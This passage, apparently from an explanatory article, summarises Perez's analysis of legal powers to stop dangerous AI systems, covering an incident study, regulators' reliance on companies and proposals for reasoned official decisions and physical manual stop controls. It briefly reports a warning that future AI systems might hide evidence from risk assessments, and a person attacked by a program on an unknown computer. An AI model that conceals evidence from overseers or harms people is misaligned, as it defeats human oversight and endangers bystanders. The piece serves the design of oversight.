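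Perez found only two legal triggers based on danger that do not depend on the company's own judgment. Korea permits an emergency shutdown when harm is imminent, and Vietnam gives the authorities a temporary power to suspend older systems they consider seriously dangerous.

The incident study partly supports this objection. In 340 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. Some were borderline cases that Perez's rules placed in this group, and an operator may sometimes have had good reason to continue. But some operators were clearly wrong to continue. OpenAI, for instance, let a test of its agents continue despite an alert less than two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

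Officials are more independent, but they often depend on the same companies for information. Cruise did not tell California's Department of Motor Vehicles that one of its driverless taxis had dragged a pedestrian. Perez contrasts this with aviation, where airlines have their own engineers who can challenge a manufacturer, and independent investigators examine accidents. Companies that use an AI model, by contrast, usually cannot inspect it.

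The evidence may become less reliable as AI systems improve. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that future systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments while being able to hide evidence. A bystander's video or a victim's server logs would be harder for such a system to alter, because the company does not control them.

One way to reconcile the two sides is to leave the decision with officials but require them to make one. Perez proposes that when an operator provides credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority would have to evaluate the evidence and give a reasoned decision within a set period. Lawmakers could extend this rule to complaints from the public. To prevent too many alerts, they could limit it to complaints with supporting evidence and set the shortest deadlines for threats to life.

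Perez also recommends limiting emergency orders so that a wrongful stop does less harm. Each order would state its reasons, identify the particular activity to stop, and expire after a short time unless officials showed that it was still necessary. The affected company could quickly ask for a review.

Because no official can act in the few seconds before a machine hurts someone, Perez wants the law to require a clearly marked manual control for AI agents that operate physical equipment. Anyone present could use it to start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge, and it would have to work independently of the agent. This could protect a child in front of a robot, but not someone like Scott Shambaugh, who was attacked by a program running on an unknown computer.
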